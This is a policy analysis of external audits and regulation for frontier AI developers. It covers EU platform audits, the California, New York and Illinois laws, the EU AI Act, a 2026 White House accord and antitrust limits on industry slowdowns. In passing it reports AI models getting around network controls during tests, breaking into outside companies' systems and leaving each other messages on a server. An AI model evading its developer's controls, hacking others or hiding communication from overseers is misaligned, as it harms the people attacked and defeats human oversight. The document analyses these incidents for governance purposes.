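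FTI ignored the industry group's advice and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system contributed to such risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO, as the law allowed. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. But FTI was not strict on every issue. It found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, whereas the Commission preliminarily found that X did not.

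The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, and has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. It is hard to say how much the audits contributed to these fines, because the Commission bases its decisions on its own investigations. An audit alone may not change what a platform does. For example, FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site.

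Of the four cases, this one most resembles frontier AI. The systemic risk duties are about as open-ended as a developer's promise to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and auditors who lack a standard for either are likely to fall back on checking paperwork. But users and researchers can see much of what a platform does, such as which adverts it shows, and can challenge an audit that gets this wrong, whereas they can't see a developer's internal tests.

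The two fields have also begun to overlap. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to hire a DSA auditor. Services designated in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, which suggests that ChatGPT's will appear in 2027. The audit will cover ChatGPT's duties as a search engine, not how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

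### Audits as a line of defence

Supporters of external audits expect auditors to find problems that a company's staff have missed or would rather not report, and companies to behave better when they expect a competent check. The EU audits provide some evidence of the first effect, and the Gujarat trial provides some evidence of the second. The evidence for both effects is thinner in frontier AI. METR found weak reasoning in Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, before METR had examined anything.

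One objection is that an audit can't stop anything by itself. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, and Pornhub has so far been able to ignore its auditor. Supporters can reply that a regulator needs reliable information before it can act. But then an AI audit whose results go only to the developer is a weak safeguard, because no one else can act on them.

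Critics can also point out that auditors check what is easy to check, as EU auditors did when they were strict about notices to users and lenient about systemic risk. Clearer standards would help, but auditors can start work years before those standards exist, as they did in the EU.

The rarity of catastrophes is a harder problem. Planting faults for auditors to find, such as an open connection in a supposedly isolated test environment, would show which auditors are careless, but not whether a careful auditor can recognise a danger that the supervisor hasn't thought of.

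### Is a weak audit worse than none?

The most worrying objection to audits is that a bad one does harm, because people who trust it take fewer precautions. Suppose 30% of developers have a serious gap in their controls, and a weak auditor approves 95% of the sound developers and 80% of the others. About 27% of the developers it approves still have the gap, so its approval provides almost no information. A strong auditor that approved the same share of sound developers but only 10% of the faulty ones would reduce that to about 4%. The danger is that customers and officials see the same certificate from either auditor.

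This charge fits Enron well, since investors relied on accounts that Andersen had approved. It fits Gujarat less well, even though the auditors there concealed most violations. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system was unreliable, and the regulator itself inspected about four in five plants in the year before the trial. The old audits wasted money, but they don't seem to have misled the people most closely involved.

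The usual reply is that without an audit, people would rely on the company's own assurances, which are no more reliable. A weak audit at least produces a signed statement that somebody can later test. Researchers could expose Gujarat's auditors by repeating their measurements, and could criticise the EU audits because platforms have to publish them. This reply is good when reports are public and list what the auditor could not check, but much weaker when a developer can keep the report private and advertise only that it passed.

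Whether a weak audit is worse than none therefore depends largely on what people do with a pass. If they take the same precautions they would have taken anyway, the audit costs some money and may turn up a few problems. A weak audit is dangerous when a pass replaces another protection. A regulator might skip an inspection because a company passed, or the law might shield the company from lawsuits, as the first version of California's SB 813 would partly have done. Similarly, if an auditor approves the network diagrams for a developer's test environments and the engineers then stop checking the connections themselves, the developer would have been safer without the audit.

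## What do current laws and voluntary commitments require?

Three US states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and only Illinois requires an independent audit. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The EU AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no penalties.

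New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require audits (New York State Senate, 2026). Summaries of the law disagree on these points. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives a start date of 1 July 2027 and lists audits among the duties. The disagreement may arise from changes to the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced the original text entirely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

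California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The Illinois law, enacted in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require developers to have a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the same dates in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

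### What the three state laws have in common

The three laws share much of their wording. Their main duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The frontier model threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the laws by moving most of its computing to those stages.

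All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

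A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. But the laws don't set a minimum standard for any of these topics. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is slightly more demanding, but a developer could still comply by describing weak security in detail.

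Each state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Voluntary promises therefore become legally enforceable once a company puts them in its framework, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These laws seem to allow changes like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which the company explained publicly in February 2026.

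When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

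Every three months, unless they arrange another schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This may be one of the more useful duties, since the 2026 incidents happened in internal tests. But developers conduct the assessments themselves, and the public doesn't see the summaries.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
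|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |
| Controls | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, in more detail | The same as California | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model |
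| Outside checks | No audit; framework describes any use of third parties | No audit; framework describes any use of third parties | Yearly independent audit | No audit; the Code calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
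| Staff protection | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | None in the Act | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | EU whistleblower rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, but the statute allows $3 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement with the state that names their main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Both states charge developers for the cost of running the scheme.

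### Which incidents a developer must report

The states define a *critical safety incident* so narrowly that most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not count. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which by definition involves harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale.

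Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models got around the company's network controls during a test of hacking ability. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this was deception and whether the test was designed to elicit it.

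In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that rarely reads its test transcripts will therefore have less to report than one that searches them thoroughly, although the rule is sensible because developers can't report incidents they don't know about. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and this kind of deadline would not have made it look sooner.

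Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. New York will publish a yearly summary of them without company names from 2028, and Illinois will do the same from 2029. Because there are so few developers, the summaries may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. The public can also report incidents to either state, which might help if the victim of an attack notices it before the developer does.

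### Protection for staff

Illinois bans developers from retaliating against a *covered employee* who reports that the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe what they report, and must report it to the state, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

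That list doesn't include outside auditors. This matters because one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith, and the amendment doesn't specify a recipient. An engineer who tells an auditor that the company is ignoring its framework would therefore have a good claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the engineer said only that a test seemed rushed, unless the company had promised a more thorough test in its framework.

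Large developers in Illinois must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. They must give an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors other than those the employee has accused. California has very similar rules. New York's Act has no section on staff protection, so employees there rely on the state's general employment law.

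### The Illinois audit

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. That section includes the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting and staff protection are in other sections. The auditor will see some information about how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe it, but doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident on time.

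Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer that also buys its consulting services. The Act also does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client, or penalize an auditor that writes a careless or dishonest report. Gujarat's old pollution rules were stricter on both points, but auditors there still concealed most violations.

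The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably meet the expertise requirement by hiring a few specialists. The standards requirement is harder to apply because the accepted standards cover fields like financial accounting, and there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI.

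The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These are reasonable precautions for model weights or descriptions of security flaws, but a ban on notes would make it hard to check a long log. The Act refers only to "materials" and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model. An auditor would need to do both to find out whether people follow the written procedures.

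The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough authority. This assessment is the most promising part of the audit because it goes beyond comparing a framework with a checklist. An auditor could ask, for instance, whether the person responsible for safety has ever managed to delay a release. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

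The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. The two authorities can ask for access to the report, also subject to redactions. The Act protects the confidentiality of any unredacted report they hold, but it doesn't clearly entitle them to one. Without it, they would struggle to judge whether a redaction was justified.

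The Act also has no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hires its auditor in January 2028 and receives the report in November would have until December to publish it, and a slower audit would push publication into 2029.

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million if a developer fails to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a level 2 audit would cost at least about that much, so a developer might not pay for a thorough audit just to avoid the fine. If the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for the breach, but the penalty isn't automatic, and the Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations.

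Developers may eventually be able to comply with state law by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Illinois will accept one only if it requires independent audits of catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Unless Congress overrides the state law, Illinois developers can't avoid the audit by following a federal standard that omits one. New York accepts federal substitutes only for its incident reports.

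Judging by the old audit rules in Gujarat, the Illinois audit is unlikely to be very reliable on its own. The Illinois requirement is still better than California's new laws on auditors because developers must have an audit and can't keep the whole report private, so researchers and journalists could criticise a lenient auditor.

### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

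The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to that chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their models for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They can skip this if the model is similar to one whose safety they have already established, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a genuine search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but it could become a routine excuse if developers offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

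These are evaluations of a model and not audits of a company, so they could miss an open internet connection in a test environment. The Code covers the company itself in a separate commitment on who is responsible for risk. Signatories assign four tasks:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Senior managers own the risks that arise from their part of the business.
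- A senior risk officer supports and monitors those managers.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, provides assurance that the arrangement works, with outside help where appropriate.

This closely resembles the three lines model and what Schuett recommended in arguing for internal audit at frontier developers. Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles enough resources and to not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities. None of the three state laws requires an internal audit function, though they do require the framework to describe internal governance.

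The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would therefore fit these categories more easily than the state definitions, although lawyers could dispute whether the Code applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

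The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties under the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. In New York and Illinois, the Attorney General can only sue for a penalty. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while the largest penalty for a repeat violation in either state would be $3 million. The European powers are a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

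### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though both had signed an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023.

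The accord has four parts, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company should have controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking other systems. The company also sets up internal monitoring and works with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls are effective. A board committee then evaluates the reports from the internal and external auditors.

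The design is sensible and includes more of the three lines model than most companies had described publicly. But the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves room for later legislation, stating that it could eventually be sensible to write the steps into law.

The Super Intelligence Force, an administration task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, follows up on the accord. In October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The original accord set no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed to the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, citing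 a White House statement).

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists, but probably not how much authority it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms, if the company publishes them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
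| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Whether it met, but probably not what it decided |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Hiring early could help, since an auditor could point out gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write a company's standards is then badly placed to criticise them. As Stan notes, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

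The deadlines will probably lead to the most change at SpaceX, Google and Meta, none of which is known to have a continuing arrangement with outside assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that their embedded assessors count, although none of those assessors is auditing the whole company.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

Supporters present the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", and Trump argued that the companies will police each other because "their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

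Some people outside the companies also welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate. He added that companies also need that freedom to improve safety.

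Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubts that it is wise to put "so much faith in self-policing", citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, was also cautious, saying on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

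Trump's argument is right about some harms. A company that lets a model attack its customers will lose business. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, though no known law forced it to. But the argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because a company can lose only what it has, while the damage to other people could be far greater. Companies also can't police each other very effectively when most of the relevant evidence is confidential.

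### How well companies kept earlier promises

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) includes a promise of internal and external *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the models available at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

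*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and co-authors, 2025) scores all 16 companies that made the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and public evidence that each company had met each criterion. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details private, so the scores probably understate what they did. But some companies may have earned points for public statements that nobody verified.

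The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. Two years after making a public promise, many companies had not shown that they were keeping it, and outsiders had no right to find out. Wang and co-authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a pledge that was easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. METR later counted 12 companies with published frameworks, but some of those had joined the pledge after Seoul, so several of the original signatories had not kept their promise. Still, the pledge led to results that people could check, and state laws now require similar documents from the largest developers.

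The record suggests that most of the accord's six signatories will produce some evidence that they met the commitments with a clear result and a date, such as hiring an auditor. Their promise to have "minimum internal standards" is closer to the vague commitments of 2023. A company could make that promise more credible by putting the standards in its safety framework, where California could already penalise a breach. Its lawyers may advise against this because it would expose the company to penalties.

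### Federal bills

No federal law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse at the end of September. Speaker Johnson said at the time that technological progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House AI task force obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive".

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or the other bills that would put outside checks on frontier developers. One of the others, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, relies on the government instead of private auditors. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day.

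Some developers, including OpenAI, also want federal rules. A single standard would spare companies from complying with several slightly different state laws. But federal legislation could also weaken the existing rules. The Great American AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would override state laws for three years. If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, the Illinois audits might not begin on time.

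## What are the arguments for and against relying on government regulation?

Most US law on frontier AI so far requires companies to disclose information. Disclosure is one of four broad ways to regulate a developer, and the four differ greatly in what a government must do.

| Form | How it acts on the developer | What the authorities must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | It must publish or report its plans, tests and incidents | What a full and honest disclosure would contain | Spot omissions and punish them |
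| Safety standards with inspection | It must work in a certain way | Which practices reduce the risk | Enter, examine and order changes |
| Licensing before release | It must wait for approval | Whether a particular model is safe enough | Decide quickly, and refuse |
| Liability after harm | It must pay for damage it causes | Who caused the harm, and whether they were careless | Collect enough money to change behaviour |

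Disclosure rules require the least expertise from regulators because the company does the analysis. Ziosi and co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see disclosure laws like California's as a way to gather evidence for later rules, provided public bodies verify what companies disclose.

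A regulator has to know what good practice is before it can set standards. This is easy for some controls, such as the isolation of test environments, but nobody knows how to inspect a company for an acceptably low chance of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a regulatory proposal from OpenAI, finds that most of what the scheme would need, including measurement methods and institutions to carry out assessments, does not exist yet.

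Licensing is harder still, since the regulator must judge a model before the public has used it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a version modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Requiring a licence for release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though, because the attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Amodei's proposal would deal with such cases mainly through separate security and incident-reporting requirements.

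Liability doesn't require anyone to predict a harm. But it works only if victims know who harmed them, and two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed anything. The developer also has to be able to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $20 billion. The expected damage is $200 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $20 million. The developer would lose money by spending $50 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent four times that amount in expected damage.

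### The case for regulation

The same gap between private and public losses is the main economic argument for regulation in general. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that the risks fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction with an AI company. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has mocked this as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the worry that regulation would stifle AI, but it doesn't show that regulation would make AI safer.

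Supporters also argue that competition puts a careful company at a disadvantage. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon need to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Felstead recalls a 2023 open letter that asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

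The best reply is that companies can resist competitive pressure, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did when they held back work in 2026 without any law forcing them to. But each company could decide for itself when to resume, and each acted after it had become hard to deny that something was wrong. A law could require every developer in a market to take the same precaution before that point.

A third argument for regulation is that only a government can force a company to open its records or stop a release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reports from AI companies have been insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more insight into how companies use models internally. The heavy redactions in METR's work at Anthropic support this argument.

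The obvious danger is that officials will use the same power for other purposes. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, a scholar named Stout warns that a framework meant to keep models from foreign adversaries could later help officials pressure developers over lawful content. Supporters can answer that legislatures can write limits into the law. Amodei would confine the power to block a release to his four risks and add protection against political favouritism. Such limits help only if a court can enforce them quickly, since a model kept off the market for a few months can lose most of its commercial life.

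Finally, private audits need to be required by law, because otherwise a developer can decline them. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes a similar point about government review in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that a presidential order in June 2026 laid the groundwork for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Customers and insurers could demand audits instead, but they have little reason to pay for an audit of a risk that falls on everyone else.

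### Could rival companies agree on limits by themselves?

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, several might agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, regardless of the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a pact to stop developing or releasing models looks a lot like one.

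According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor that tests models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also make it easier to prove in court that an agreement exists.

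It is also unclear whether courts would accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI development, because the possible harm is so large and falls on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

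On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs place most of the alleged coordination on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

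*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. This looks like the complaint's weak point, because an executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't obviously promised anything. But the statements also include an awkward exchange in which Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one.

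Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Officials have been hostile to the idea. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. By contrast, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the antitrust agencies for *safe harbors*, conditions under which joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity would be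 lawful.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most oppose a formal exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several mention business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it is likely to challenge a plan. One respondent warns that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objects to letting agencies trade off competition against safety, because the agencies lack the expertise and the *Professional Engineers* ruling may forbid it. The Chamber does not say who the respondents were or how many it consulted, so their answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

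Rival developers can probably cooperate a good deal without a new law, for example by sharing information about security flaws or agreeing on how to test for them. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for this than the debate suggests. Agreeing on when to stop training or delay a release carries far more legal risk. Felstead points out that a statute requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would remove most of that risk, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. This legal risk considerably strengthens the argument from competition for regulation, because it weakens the reply that companies could solve the problem among themselves.

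A US waiver would also not settle the matter in other countries. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that there is no one in Europe the companies can ask for a waiver.

### The case against

The most familiar objection is that rules lag behind models. Amodei, who wants regulation, concedes that Congress can take several years to act and that AI may change completely in that time. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in the two years a legislature might need to pass a bill. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting goals in a statute and leaving the details to an agency, but agencies can be slow too. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European approval process.

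Critics also argue that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, a point Amodei attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Ziosi and co-authors likewise say that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. A regulator needs deep expertise to decide whether a model is safe to release, but much less to find out whether a company ran the tests it had promised. Governments can also hire experts, as the UK has done at AISI, or rely on licensed private assessors.

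Fixed rules can miss the biggest risks even when experts write them. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own safety policy. He expects that a company given a rigid list of requirements may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the worst dangers are not on the list. Laws are also much harder to rewrite than company policies. This is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk, and preferred disclosure laws until the risks became clearer.

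This is a good argument against detailed lists of tests, but a weaker one against powers to inspect and investigate, because an inspector can follow up a problem that nobody had in mind when the law was written. For example, an investigator at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked why models were leaving each other messages on a software server, even though no threshold covers that.

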